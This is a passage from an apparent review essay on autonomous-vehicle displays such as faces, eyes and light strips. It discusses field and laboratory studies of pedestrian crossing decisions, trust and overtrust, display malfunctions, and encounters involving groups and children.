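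The car, which had no display, encountered 67 people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle on the campus. The pedestrians among them reported seeing no driver but mostly managed the encounter smoothly. Problems arose when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. The researchers had planned this to imitate an unreliable pedestrian detector. On the second day the driver approached faster, stopped later, and briefly moved forward again after stopping.

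Later studies with hidden drivers and no display produced mixed results. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2019) reports that some pedestrians in everyday traffic were surprised by the empty seat and others did not notice it, but all crossed in front of the car. A Dutch field study with 130 people, in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020), found that pedestrians did change their behaviour when they met such a car. AlAdawy's photographs may explain why some people miss the empty seat.

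These experiments show that people can cross in front of an apparently driverless car without any signal from it, at least when it moves predictably. To be useful, a face would have to improve on crossings without a signal.

### The Nottingham car

Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) used the method in *On face value* to test a face on a Nissan Leaf at the University of Nottingham. Their driver wore a costume made of reinforced cardboard and real seat material. A second researcher sat in plain view in the back, like a robotaxi passenger, and changed the displays with push buttons.

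The displays used blue-green LEDs, in a panel on the front of the bonnet and a strip above the windscreen. The team compared three designs with a car that showed nothing:

- The face, nicknamed Hathaway, had eyes, eyebrows and a mouth. Its eyes moved from side to side as the car drove along. When somebody was waiting to cross, the eyes paused on that person's side, the mouth smiled, and a speech bubble said "I am giving way".
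- The abstract eye was a cluster of lights that slid back and forth along the strip. It narrowed like a pupil to show that the car had detected a pedestrian, and blinked to show that it was giving way.
- The car icon appeared on the bonnet panel with the words "giving way", while the cluster of lights on the strip indicated which side the pedestrian was on.

The abstract eye's blinks spelled out "I, AV" in Morse code (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023, *I, AV*). Passers-by would have had to know Morse code to read the message.

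The car followed a fixed route past three zebra crossings and one unmarked place where people often crossed. It kept to the campus speed limit of 20 mph, braked gently, and gave way to everyone who wanted to cross. The researcher in the back switched the display to "giving way" as the car began to brake.

This arrangement was safe and realistic, but it left the displays little chance to improve anyone's decision. Pedestrians already expect a car to stop at a zebra crossing, and this one always did. Nobody could make the mistake of trusting a face on a car that was driving on, so the team couldn't count how many such mistakes a display prevented. Of the 520 pedestrians on the video, only four crossed behind the car, three when it had the face and one when it had no display.

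### Longer looks and slower crossings

Three researchers coded what pedestrians did in 130 minutes of video, divided about equally between the four conditions.

| Display | Pedestrians filmed | Average time to cross | Average look at the car | Made a hand gesture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and "I am giving way" | 276 | 8.5 s | 2.9 s | 9.1% |
| Car icon and "giving way" | 71 | 8.0 s | 2.3 s | 18.3% |
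| Abstract eye | 74 | – | 1.9 s | 21.6% |
| No display | 99 | 7.6 s | 1.9 s | 9.1% |

People looked at the car for a second longer when it had the face than when it had no display, and they took 0.9 seconds longer to cross, probably because some of them slowed down to look. In the video, a few stopped or paused on the road, often to take a photograph, but more than 80% in every condition kept a steady pace.

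Large and colleagues attribute the slower crossings to curiosity rather than confusion. That is plausible, but a curious pedestrian still spends longer in the road. The extra time is harmless in front of a stopped car but could matter in the next lane, where an oncoming car at 20 mph covers 8 m in 0.9 seconds.

It is also uncertain whether the face caused the delay. In about the same amount of footage, the cameras recorded nearly four times as many pedestrians while the face was displayed as while the car icon was. The face may have been on display when lectures ended, or it may have drawn a crowd. Either way, people in a crowd tend to match one another's pace and look where others are looking, and reporting the results per person, as the researchers did, doesn't correct for this. They also didn't record the car's speed and braking, so it isn't clear whether the car approached in the same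 way each time.

One of the published figures on crossing times is probably wrong. The test had 210 degrees of freedom, which implies 214 timed crossings, not 520. With so few crossings and a standard deviation of about two seconds, the half-second difference between the face and the icon is too small to produce the published p-value of 0.020. The difference between the face and no display (p = 0.004) is better supported.

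Longer looks help a pedestrian decide only if they come before the decision. The researchers counted looks both before and during the crossing, and could not separate looks at the display from looks at the car. A pedestrian who stepped out because the car had slowed, and then stared at the smile on its bonnet, would have added to the average looking time for the face without using it to decide.

The light strip attracted no measurable extra attention. People looked at the car for an average of 1.9 seconds with the abstract eye, the same as with no display. De Winter and Dodou describe a similar result from real traffic, where Shutko and colleagues found in 2018 that pedestrians looked no more often at a supposedly automated car when it had a display. In Nottingham, both displays that drew longer looks used the bonnet panel, so the panel's size and position may explain part of the face's advantage.

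About one pedestrian in eight gestured at the car, most of them apparently to say thank you. Large and colleagues take this as support for human-like designs, because people seem to expect a social exchange even without a visible driver. Yet the face drew no more gestures per person than the blank car, and about half as many as the other two displays. Crowding may also explain this, since one person can wave on behalf of a whole group. Some people may also have been waving at a driver they assumed was there.

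### What the pedestrians said

Researchers at the crossings invited people who had met the car to fill in an online survey, and 64 did. Two thirds were aged 18 to 24. Thirty-three said the car was driving itself, and 20 were unsure. The disguise failed with one group of students, who walked up to the car and saw the driver's arms.

Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 said they had noticed a display before deciding, and ten said it had influenced them. All ten had seen either the face or the car icon. Another 25 had not realized before crossing that the car had a display, and one was unsure.

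So most people never interpreted the signal. Among those who noticed a display in time, more than half said it affected their decision, which suggests a more visible one could influence more people. But the share who noticed was probably lower among pedestrians in general, because the team deliberately approached people who had reacted noticeably to the car, and people interested in such vehicles were more likely to scan the survey's code. Respondents could also answer later, when it would be hard to remember whether they had seen the smile just before or just after stepping out.

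Survey respondents were asked for the single most important piece of information in deciding to cross. Of the 62 answers, 50 concerned the car's speed, distance or position, 10 named the display, and 2 named the behaviour of other people.

Respondents nevertheless wanted future automated vehicles to communicate with them. Of 35 answers about what such a vehicle should convey, 25 named an explicit signal such as a gesture, a light or a sound, and three mentioned eye contact with the driver. The most common single answer was still the vehicle's speed or behaviour, given ten times.

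Respondents also rated the display they had seen:

| Display | Found the message clear | Were confident they had understood it | Trusted it | Average liking, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and "I am giving way" | 15 of 23 | 15 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 4.1 |
| Car icon and "giving way" | 14 of 23 | 16 of 23 | 16 of 23 | 3.7 |
| Abstract eye | 3 of 18 at most | 4 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 3.6 |

In the survey by Large and colleagues, more people were confident about the car icon than about the face, and 16 trusted the icon compared with 12 who trusted the face. The face led on clarity by one person. Large and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that the face received the highest ratings for clarity, confidence and trust. *Ghost Busting*, an early account of the same survey by Large, Hallewell and colleagues, ranked the icon first for clarity.

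These differences between the face and the icon were not statistically significant, and neither was the face's lead in liking. The abstract eye, however, was clearly harder to understand than either.

The car displayed the face alongside a sentence describing what it was doing. A pedestrian could have ignored the eyes and the smile, read "I am giving way", and found the display clear. To isolate the effect of the face, the team would have needed to test the face and the sentence separately.

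The face display did no better than the car icon, which also came with words and is the closest available comparison. If a face made the words clearer or more trustworthy, it should have done better. The comparison is imperfect because the face's message was in the first person and the icon's was not, and the strip above the windscreen also behaved differently. Still, the result gives no sign that a face makes a written message easier to understand.

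The abstract eye, a patch of light sliding along a strip, was the only human-like display without words, and it failed. Because it barely resembled an eye, its failure is weak evidence about recognizable eyes. It does suggest that designers can't count on pedestrians to work out a subtle biological metaphor while crossing a road.

A respondent's confidence also doesn't show that they understood the message correctly. The published results give ratings and selected comments, not the number of people who correctly described each message. One person reported understanding that the face's eyes "were looking out for people", which describes the car's awareness but not that it was giving way. Another called the display "a friendly give way!", which captures the intention, but that person could have got it from the speech bubble.

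### Eyes on real cars in Tokyo

In 2023, Gui and colleagues in Tokyo mounted physical eyes on a real car, drove it in a public open space and turned the eyes toward pedestrians who had received no explanation. The pedestrians then filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers sorted their answers into themes.

The study asked people what they thought about the eyes and did not test whether they crossed at the right moment. It was meant to generate hypotheses for later experiments. In a later literature review, the group cites it as evidence that eyes can create a warmer atmosphere but were not a primary factor in pedestrians' trust in the car. Trust had been one of the main attractions of eyes since Jaguar Land Rover's pods, so this is a modest result among people who encountered the eyes without preparation.

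The 2026 test by Gui and colleagues was more controlled. They closed off an outdoor area with cones and signs and used a vehicle that really drove itself, at up to 20 km/h. It either stopped about 3 m short of the participant or drove past. Depending on the trial, it showed animated eyes, a green or red light strip, or nothing. The eyes again looked towards the participant only if the vehicle was going to stop.

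Each of the 20 participants made one practice crossing and then six test crossings, one for each combination of display and behaviour. They started 3.2 m back from the road, where they could not see the vehicle. The vehicle took eight seconds to reach the crossing point. When it passed a marker, an observer told the participant to start walking, and the display came on shortly afterwards. Participants had to decide whether to cross in front of the vehicle or let it pass.

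The type of display made no significant difference to when people began to cross. Besides the pooling of their data with data from AI personas, the procedure made an effect harder to detect. Everyone started walking on the observer's cue and, at a normal pace of 1.2 m/s, needed nearly three seconds to reach the edge of the road. Even someone who understood the eyes immediately had to walk that distance first, so a quicker decision would not always have led to an earlier crossing.

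On five-point scales, participants rated their confidence in their decisions at 3.5 on average, their trust in the vehicle at 3.0, and the displays' helpfulness at 3.8. These averages combine several conditions, and the helpfulness question covered the eyes and the light strip together, so the ratings don't show which display people trusted more or found more useful. In interviews, participants said that relying only on speed and distance made them more anxious and that the displays reassured them.

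Both displays had problems that would be easy to miss indoors. Strong sunlight washed out the light strip, so some people couldn't tell whether it was on. Three participants didn't know whether green was meant for them or described what the vehicle was about to do. The eyes were also ambiguous, and two participants thought they showed which direction the vehicle would go next.

In the interviews, three people said they preferred the lights because they were more direct, and two preferred the eyes because they conveyed more emotion, but five people are too few to show which display is more popular. The group's 2022 headset experiment suggested that men and women respond differently to eyes, but this test can't show whether they do because only four of its 20 participants were women.

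### Why displays do better in the laboratory

In Chang's headset experiments, participants decided faster and made fewer errors when the vehicle had eyes. Neither the Nottingham study nor the Tokyo tests found that a face or eyes improved crossing decisions on a real surface with a real car. Part of this gap comes from what the researchers measured. In the 2022 headset experiment, half of the clips showed a cart that drove on, and participants without a display had to guess. In Nottingham, every car stopped and almost everyone crossed in front of it. A signal can help people who are guessing far more than people who would have chosen correctly without it.

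The designs also differed. Nottingham's face had words and a smile, the Tokyo eyes had neither, and the headset studies used other designs. The field studies did not include a headset experiment with the same display and task, so nobody can calculate how much of the benefit disappears on a road.

The effect of a vehicle's face is almost certainly weaker on a real street than in tests, because people there divide their attention. De Winter and Dodou note that researchers have tested most displays online or in virtual reality, with little to distract the participants. Many tests with real vehicles took place in car parks, on test tracks or on roads closed to other traffic. The 2026 Tokyo test was one of these. Its participants knew they were there to assess a vehicle, and only one vehicle was coming. They rated the test's similarity to real life at 3.1 out of 5.

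Laboratory participants almost always notice the display, so the results mostly show how people respond after noticing it. If 90% of people understand a face once they have looked at it, but only 40% look before deciding whether to cross, the face can inform at most 36% of them. The 40% is roughly the share of waiting respondents in Nottingham who noticed a display in time. For many designs, making the display more noticeable would therefore help more than refining the expression, although a more noticeable display can also distract people from other traffic.

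Pedestrians on a real road also get less time to look than De Clercq's participants, who could watch each yielding car from 50 m away until it drove off again. In Nottingham, some people were already standing at the kerb when the car approached, while others walked up as it was slowing down, so they had different amounts of time to see the display. If the car braked gently from 20 mph, at 2 m/s², it stopped in about four and a half seconds. During that time, the face display alternated between the smile and the written message, and if people were waiting on both sides of the road, the message also had to alternate between the two sides. Someone who checked the car for only half a second might have seen the smile without the message that explained it.

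Repetition also helps laboratory participants, as it did with the smile in de Clercq's experiment. Even the Tokyo field test began with a practice crossing. De Winter and Dodou agree that people quickly get used to new displays, but they question whether pedestrians under time pressure would rely on what they had learned rather than on what feels intuitive.

Pedestrians who are unsure are likely to wait until a real car slows down, because it can hurt them. By then the face has lost most of its value as an early signal. In the Tokyo field test, participants knew a researcher could stop the vehicle by remote control, which may have made them trust it more readily than they would on an ordinary street.

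Novelty can make road results look better too, which complicates the comparison. Most people in Nottingham had probably never seen a driverless car, let alone one with a face, and some were excited enough to film it. If faces became common, people would probably look at them for less than 2.9 seconds and stop photographing them in the middle of the road. They would also have more chances to learn what the expressions mean. A short field study captures neither change because it tests people while the faces are still new to them.

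## Trust in a machine with a face, and when it goes too far

People can like a display without trusting it. Trust is the expectation that a machine will do what you need it to do when you could get hurt if it doesn't, so a pedestrian can find a smiling car delightful and still wait for it to stop. In the Nottingham study, the face scored highest for liking but not for trust.

Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, call trust appropriate when it matches what the system can do. Other researchers call such trust "calibrated". Overtrust means relying on a machine or its signal more than its reliability warrants. Distrust is the opposite error, and a pedestrian who ignores an accurate display mostly loses time. A face that makes everyone more trusting would therefore help people who trust the car too little but endanger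 people who already trust it enough.

### A car called Iris

Most evidence that human features make people trust an automated car comes from people inside the car. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The third had the same automated car, but with a name (Iris), a female gender, and a recorded human voice that delivered almost the same script.

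After about six minutes of driving, participants rated how much they liked and trusted the car, and how well it could sense, anticipate and plan. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a collision the researchers had made practically unavoidable. The researchers measured the change in each person's heart rate, and students rated how startled each person looked on video. The researchers counted staying calm as a sign of trust.

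| Measure | Automated car | Automated car called Iris | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed to have a human-like mind (0 to 10) | 5.86 | 7.30 | 0.002 |
| Overall trust | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Trust reported in the questionnaire | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Calmness in the collision | −0.35 | 0.39 | 0.001 |
| Liking | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The scores for trust, calmness and liking are standardized, so zero is roughly the average of all participants. Iris scored higher on overall trust, which averaged eight questionnaire items with heart rate and startle, but people did not report significantly more trust when asked. The two physical measures account for nearly half of the difference in overall trust. Iris's passengers may have stayed calmer because they trusted her driving, or because a familiar recorded voice is soothing.

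Iris drove no better than the nameless car, so its name and voice were not good reasons to trust it more. This doesn't prove that people trusted Iris too much, because passengers in the nameless car may have trusted it too little. Both groups looked away from the simulator less than 3% of the time, so Iris did not make people noticeably less attentive. General Motors paid for part of the research.

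Iris had a voice but no face. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes Epley's theory that human traits such as eyes or a voice can prompt people to see an object as having a mind. If the theory is right, eyes on a bonnet might increase trust as Iris's voice did.

But Iris's passengers had to judge whether Iris could drive competently, while pedestrians have to predict whether a car will yield to them, and even a competent car may keep going if it has priority. Trusting the car's competence more could even put pedestrians at risk, if they step out because they assume it will brake for anyone. They also have only a few seconds with the car, while Iris's passengers spent about 12 minutes on the two courses.

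Studies of pedestrians give less support for a trust effect. Gui and colleagues cite several that found no significant increase in trust from human-like displays. In other studies, some people felt uncomfortable or even spied on.

### What a look is worth

How far a pedestrian *should* trust a car's eyes depends on how often the eyes look at people when the car is not going to stop. We can calculate this with Bayes' rule, which shows how much evidence should change a belief. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

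Suppose that 70% of cars yield at a certain crossing, and that the eyes meet the pedestrian's in 95% of those cases. Suppose also that designers have reserved this look for yielding, so that it occurs by mistake in only 10% of the cases where the car drives on. The chance that a car that looks at her will yield is then:

(0.95 × 0.70) ÷ (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30) = 0.96

If the eyes only show detection, they still meet hers in 95% of the cases where the car yields, but also in 60% of the others, because the car has often detected her but keeps going for good reason. Replacing 0.10 with 0.60 in the formula gives 0.79. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 cars.

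| | Look reserved for yielding | Look shows only detection |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding cars that look at her, out of 700 | 665 | 665 |
| Other cars that look at her, out of 300 | 30 | 180 |
| Chance that a car that looks will yield | 96% | 79% |
| Chance that a car that doesn't look will yield | 11% | 23% |

A pedestrian who steps out whenever the eyes meet hers would be wrong about one time in 23 with the reserved look and one time in five with the detection look. The two designs could have identical eyes, and she could like them equally. If she expects to be right 96% of the time but is right only 79% of the time, the 17-point gap is overtrust.

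How likely a car is to stop after looking at a pedestrian also depends on how often cars yield at that place. Where only 30% of cars yield, a car that gives the same detection look would have a 40% chance of stopping, so most cars that looked at the pedestrian would drive on. Even a car that gives the reserved look would have only an 80% chance of stopping.

Better sensors would make a look that signals detection less useful for predicting whether the car will yield. As the car detects more of the people it isn't going to stop for, the 60% rises. If it reached 95%, the car's eyes would meet the pedestrian's equally often whether or not the car was going to stop, and a look would leave her estimate at the original 70%.

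She can also watch the car slow down. Suppose that, by the time she has to decide, 90% of yielding cars and 10% of the others have visibly slowed. Seeing the car slow would by itself raise the chance that it will yield from 70% to 95%. Adding a detection look would raise it only to 97%, if the two signals err independently. The eyes are most useful before the car brakes, which is also when she has the least other evidence to check them against.

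### When the display is wrong

Researchers have tested overtrust by making displays show false information. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) explained two symbols to 18 participants before they walked towards a virtual street. A green person on the car meant that it would yield, and a yellow hand meant that it would not. Each participant encountered the car twelve times, and for nine participants the display was wrong in the ninth encounter. The type of error alternated between participants, so four or five of the nine saw a green person on a car that drove on, and the others saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped.

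All nine waited, and the car hit nobody. Those who saw the yellow hand obeyed it even though the car had stopped for them. Those who saw the green person stayed on the pavement anyway, presumably because the car wasn't slowing. Both groups followed the cue to wait over the cue to cross.

Across the experiment, participants rated their trust in the display at 4.3 out of 5 and their confidence in the vehicle at 3.8, although a display can only be as reliable as the system that decides what it shows. Trust in the display dropped sharply during the faulty encounter and recovered in the next one. Only two of the nine people who saw an error said afterwards that the car had not behaved as expected.

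Holländer and colleagues suggest that the fast recovery may be a sign of overtrust. A display that is right eleven times out of twelve deserves a fair amount of trust for many purposes, but not for crossing a road, where one false signal that a car will stop can be fatal.

A larger experiment did produce collisions. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) had 60 people walk across a street projected onto the surfaces of a room. A car came round a blind bend at 48 km/h. When it was going to yield, a thick white band of light pulsed around its top edges and grille. For some participants, the light came on a second before the car began to brake, and for others, a second after. The consent form had told everyone that the light meant the car was yielding.

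After 36 normal encounters, the light came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car kept its speed. About 35% of participants walked onto the road. Some were more than a metre into the lane when the car arrived, and it hit them. When a car without the light failed to yield, participants almost never entered the road.

At 48 km/h, the car took 2.8 seconds to cover the 38 m. A person walking at a normal pace of 1.2 m/s needs 3.5 seconds to cross the 4.2 m lane, so even someone who set off the instant the light came on could not have crossed in time. Other participants started forward, noticed that the car wasn't slowing, and stepped back.

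The 35% is probably too high for a real street because participants knew that the virtual car couldn't hurt them, even though the researchers had excluded seven people who often walked in front of cars that weren't yielding. They had also made the light brighter after people in pilot tests sometimes overlooked it. Many pedestrians in Nottingham overlooked the displays, and a display that people overlook can't mislead them. A more noticeable face would therefore help more when it is right and do more harm when it is wrong.

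The results of the two experiments are compatible. Even if 35% of people step out in front of a car with a false signal, about 12% of groups of five would include no one who does. The small group in the 2019 experiment therefore can't show that people don't make this error.

People learned from the failure, but some did not learn enough. When the light failed again after twelve more normal encounters, some people used to the late light were on the road as the car passed, but nobody used to the early light was. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the early light had given people time to practise checking whether the car was really slowing.

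Several errors close together reduce trust more visibly. Hensch and colleagues showed 36 people videos of a car approaching through a parking area at 15 km/h with a cyan light in its windscreen. Trust rose while the light matched the car's movement and fell after several mismatches. The 17 participants aged 65 or over rated the light more favourably than the younger participants at every stage, including after the errors. The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether the older participants would also have been more likely to walk in front of the car.

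Designers have proposed showing pedestrians more information to keep their trust in line with a vehicle's reliability. *Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Faas, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) examined whether an intent display helps pedestrians calibrate their trust and cross safely. It too found that trust declined only temporarily after a single malfunction. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) considers vehicles that show pedestrians their level of confidence. A face could show low confidence with a hesitant expression, but a pedestrian might step out, thinking the car was hesitating to go.

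A display can also mislead people even when it works correctly. A car may light up because it is stopping for someone further along the road, and a woman nearer to it may think the signal is for her. Eyes are meant to prevent this by looking at one person, but much beyond 20 m people can't reliably tell which of two adjacent pedestrians the eyes are looking at, and the light in the Leeds experiment came on at 38 m. People may also assume that one car's signal applies to the rest of the traffic. Colley (2021) tested a car that warned pedestrians of other approaching vehicles, and the 20 participants preferred having the warning on the car but trusted it too much.

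### Would a false smile be worse?

These failure experiments used symbols and lights, not faces, so we can't infer from them how many people would walk in front of a car that smiled but didn't stop. There are reasons to expect either more or fewer than with a light.

A face might mislead more people if they see a mind behind it and give it the benefit of the doubt. After the collision in the simulator, participants blamed Iris and her makers less than they blamed the nameless automated car and its makers. But the other driver had clearly caused that collision. Waytz and colleagues also argue that people hold others more responsible for acts done with awareness and foresight, so a pedestrian who had just jumped back from a smiling car might feel deceived and trust it less than a car with a faulty lamp.

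A false smile might mislead fewer people than a clearer false signal would. Some of Rouchitsas and Alm's participants apparently didn't take a smile to mean the car would yield, and a false smile can't mislead such people in that way. But the same ambiguity makes the smile a poor signal when the car really is stopping.

A direct test would repeat the Leeds experiment, comparing a smile with a light that came on at the same moment and failed equally often. Researchers would need to count how many people entered the road, because questionnaire ratings of trust would not show who had acted on that trust.

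### What instruction changes

If people misjudge a display because they don't know what it means, explaining it should help. Liu and Hirayama (2023), in *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*, tested this with 32 people in the underground car park of a Japanese stadium. A driver hidden behind mirror film drove a Toyota Prius at no more than 8 km/h. After the car stopped, a screen behind the windscreen displayed *ugokimasen* (roughly, "not moving"). The researchers chose this word partly because it is vague enough that a pedestrian could think the car had broken down.

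Each participant met the car five times in each of four conditions, always in the same order. In the first, a visible driver waved them across. In the second, the car appeared driverless and had no display, and in the third it appeared driverless and displayed the text. Before the fourth, participants learned from a written explanation and a demonstration that the text appears after the car has detected a pedestrian and stopped, and that it blinks twice before the car moves off.

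After the explanation, people found the car's intention easier to understand and its behaviour easier to predict. They also felt less danger and more relief. Trust and hesitation did not change significantly. An earlier report of the experiment, *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), proposed that instruction would improve both trust and decision-making.

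Participants also walked about 5% more slowly after the explanation. Liu and Hirayama think the participants were more relaxed because they knew the car would stay where it was. Nobody needed to hurry, because the car waited until each person had finished crossing.

The explanation may have produced only part of this effect, because by the last condition each participant had already crossed in front of the car 15 times, including five times with the same text. In de Clercq's experiment, people got better at using a smile and two kinds of light through practice alone. To separate the effects of instruction and practice, the researchers would have needed another group that encountered the car 20 times without an explanation.

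Understanding a display better should not necessarily make people trust it more, especially if it sometimes goes wrong, so the missing increase in trust is not a failure. But the explanation in the car park covered only what the text meant and when it appeared, not how it could be wrong. The participants in the Leeds experiment also knew what their light meant, and about a third still walked in front of the car when it failed. Teaching people only the meaning of a signal could encourage overtrust, because they would act on it sooner and more confidently.

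Liu and Hirayama suggest that car makers could teach pedestrians through television commercials. But a manufacturer has little incentive to explain in an advertisement that its car's smile may be meant for somebody else, which is the kind of limitation Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching people about.

### Whether people can read a face without learning

In experiments, people recognize a smile or a glance on a car without training, but many don't know what it indicates about the car's next move. Gui and colleagues explain that human-like signals rely on "common sense" norms, which differ from person to person. The experiments therefore only partly support advocates of faces, who could reply that people already know what these expressions mean and don't need to be taught.

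A pedestrian can also recognize a face without knowing how reliable its signals are. In the worked example, the difference between 96% and 79% came entirely from how often the eyes looked at people the car wasn't going to stop for, and a pedestrian can't tell how often that happens by looking at the eyes. Someone who has never seen a cyan lamp on a car has an obvious reason to be unsure about it, whereas someone who sees a familiar smile may assume it means what a human smile would.

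Experience won't necessarily correct that assumption, because dangerous errors should be rare. Suppose that a car's eyes wrongly signal that it will stop once in every 1,000 looks, and that a pedestrian sees five such looks a day. After 100 days, there is a 61% chance that she has never seen an error. She would have good reason to think the eyes are usually right, but she couldn't tell an error rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. The company running the cars could measure that rate across its fleet. Until it publishes the figure, the safest way for a pedestrian to check a friendly face is to see whether the car is slowing down.

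## Groups, children, blind pedestrians and cultural differences

Most tests of eyes and faces on vehicles put one sighted adult in front of one car. On a street, the same display has to serve several people at once, including children, people who can't see it, and cyclists coming from behind. Researchers have studied these cases much less. Of the 563 eHMI-focused papers in the 2026 review by Tran and colleagues, 43 examined encounters with several pedestrians or vehicles, 30 examined age, 11 examined disability and other differences in ability, and 10 examined culture.

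### One pair of eyes and three pedestrians

Suppose a car is driving at 30 km/h towards three people waiting along the same kerb. The first is a boy, whom the sensors have missed because a parked van half hides him. A woman is standing 10 m further on, and a man a few metres beyond her. The car has detected both adults and will stop 3 m short of the woman. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it will still be moving at about 19 km/h when it passes the boy.

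Suppose also that its eyes follow the code Gui and colleagues used in 2026, in which looking at a pedestrian means "safe to cross" and looking away means "wait". The software could apply this code in three ways.

If the eyes look only at the woman, she gets the right message. The man sees them pointing at somebody else and waits, although the car will stop before it reaches him. The boy is in danger because he could mistake the woman's signal for his own and step in front of a car that has not detected him. People along a kerb are nearly in line as seen from the car, so when the car is 20 m from the boy, a gaze aimed at the woman misses him by less than 3°. That is close enough for a typical observer to feel looked at.

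If the eyes take turns, each adult gets the right message part of the time and sees "wait" for the rest. With one second per person, someone who glances at the car for half a second has a 25% chance of seeing only averted eyes when two people share the turns, and 75% when six do. Longer turns make each look easier to catch but may leave no time for the next person. 銭 and colleagues, whose rule allows up to five seconds each, left user tests of it to future work. Taking turns doesn't make the boy any safer, because looks meant for the man pass almost as close to the boy.

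If the eyes stay on the road ahead, both adults have to wait until they can see the car slowing. Once the car is close, the boy is unlikely to feel looked at, so this is the safest of the three rules for him, but the eyes give nobody any useful information. None of the rules lets the software deliberately warn the boy, because it can choose only among people it has detected.

A car's eyes don't have to address everybody at once to be useful. Human drivers also look at only one person at a time, and people cross busy streets in front of them every day. But this comparison works better for eyes that only acknowledge people than for eyes that tell them whether to cross. Pedestrians often can't see where a driver is looking, so they can hardly treat an averted gaze as a sign that the car will keep going. A driver's gaze also shifts several times in a few seconds, and a driver who is looking at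 one pedestrian may have noticed another in peripheral vision. Large eyes with a fixed code are easier to see than a driver's and encourage people to rely on them more.

### Experiments with groups

Displays that don't single anyone out can mislead people in the same way. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) reviewed 54 papers on encounters with several pedestrians or vehicles. Thirty discussed uncertainty about whom a signal is for, more than discussed any other problem, but only 16 of the 54 reported empirical studies. In one of these, a virtual-reality experiment by Dey and colleagues, an undirected yielding message made people more willing to cross even when the car was stopping for someone else. The review also describes the opposite error in a study of lights in a shared space, where most participants noticed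 the signal but did not assume it was for them, although nobody else was there.

People in groups also watch one another. On public roads, Chen and colleagues observed that most people crossing in a group did not check the traffic if someone was already on the crossing. So if one person crosses in response to a car's eyes, others who never looked at the eyes could follow. That is harmless if everyone crosses beyond the point where the car stops, but not if someone like the boy sets off when the woman does.

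The effect of people who are only standing nearby is less clear. Several experiments in the review found no effect. But *Pedestrian Groups Matter* (Hübner, Baude and Bengler, 2024), a later virtual-reality study with 42 participants, found that a simulated group at the roadside significantly affected behaviour and perceptions.

Few of these experiments used a face. One that did, *Communication of Automated Vehicles and Pedestrian Groups* (Joisten, Liu and colleagues, 2021), showed online videos to 126 people in Germany and 79 in China. The car displayed either a smiling face or a walking person, and the size of the pedestrian group varied. Group size had no overall effect on willingness to cross or on trust. But according to the 2024 review, participants in studies of this kind felt safer in a group because they believed a car could detect a group more easily than a single person. That belief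 would have been wrong for the Tokyo prototype, which detected people less reliably when they overlapped.

### Addressing people separately

Some designs are meant to give each person their own signal. *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) describes a disk-shaped prototype from 2021 that faces in all directions and uses eyes and dots to acknowledge several people or groups. Kaup and colleagues proposed lamps with separate light channels, so people in different places could see different signals. Phones or augmented-reality glasses could deliver personal messages, but only to people who have them.

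All of these still depend on the car detecting each person. The boy would see no dot for himself, but he would have to know what a missing dot means, and he might mistake the woman's dot for his own.

A projection on the road that marks where the car will stop avoids much of this problem. Tran and colleagues recommend such projections because they make clear whom the car is stopping for. The mark is also accurate for everyone who can see it, whether or not the car has detected them. The boy could see that the car would stop beyond him. Eyes can't easily show him this, because they point at a person and everyone else has to work out where the car will be.

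### When several vehicles approach

A display can also draw attention away from other traffic. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See*, put 20 people at a virtual crossing with up to four vehicles, one of which could be hidden behind a truck. Participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. The researchers counted a potential collision whenever a vehicle drove through while a participant was holding the button.

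For the hidden vehicle, this happened in 1.8% of trials when the automated car had no display and in 2.8% when it projected a green bar to show that it was yielding. With extra bars that turned yellow or red to warn of other vehicles, the rate stayed below 1.2%. Each person completed 22 trials per condition, so the increase from 1.8% to 2.8% is only about four trials out of 440. Still, the results agree with the head-tracking data, which showed that people paid less attention to the surrounding vehicles when the display showed only the car's own intention.

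The experiment didn't include a face, but a face could make the problem worse if it holds people's attention, as the one in Nottingham seemed to. There is also no obvious facial expression to show that one car is stopping but the car beside it isn't.

Even purpose-built symbols can fail to convey this message clearly. In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2024), 32 people crossed a two-lane virtual road. A stopped car projected a red zebra crossing while the far lane was unsafe and a green one when both lanes were clear. People felt safer with this display and crossed more cautiously, but the red crossing confused some of them. The designers meant it as "proceed with care", but red in traffic usually means "stop".

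### Children and older adults

Children know vehicles with faces from toys and cartoons, where the vehicle is a character and a smile is friendly. A child could therefore take a smiling car as an invitation to come closer. This risk is plausible, but most research on children is about other displays.

Charisi, Habibovic and colleagues (2017), in *Children's views on identification*, asked children about signals for "I am going to stop" and "I am going to proceed", and found that the children drew on what they knew about traffic signs. Hameed (2023), in *Towards Safe Encounters between Pedestrians and Autonomous Driverless Vehicles*, reports that children and adults both preferred text, and that children were more accepting of displays in general. Greater acceptance could put children at risk, because they may also follow a display that is wrong.

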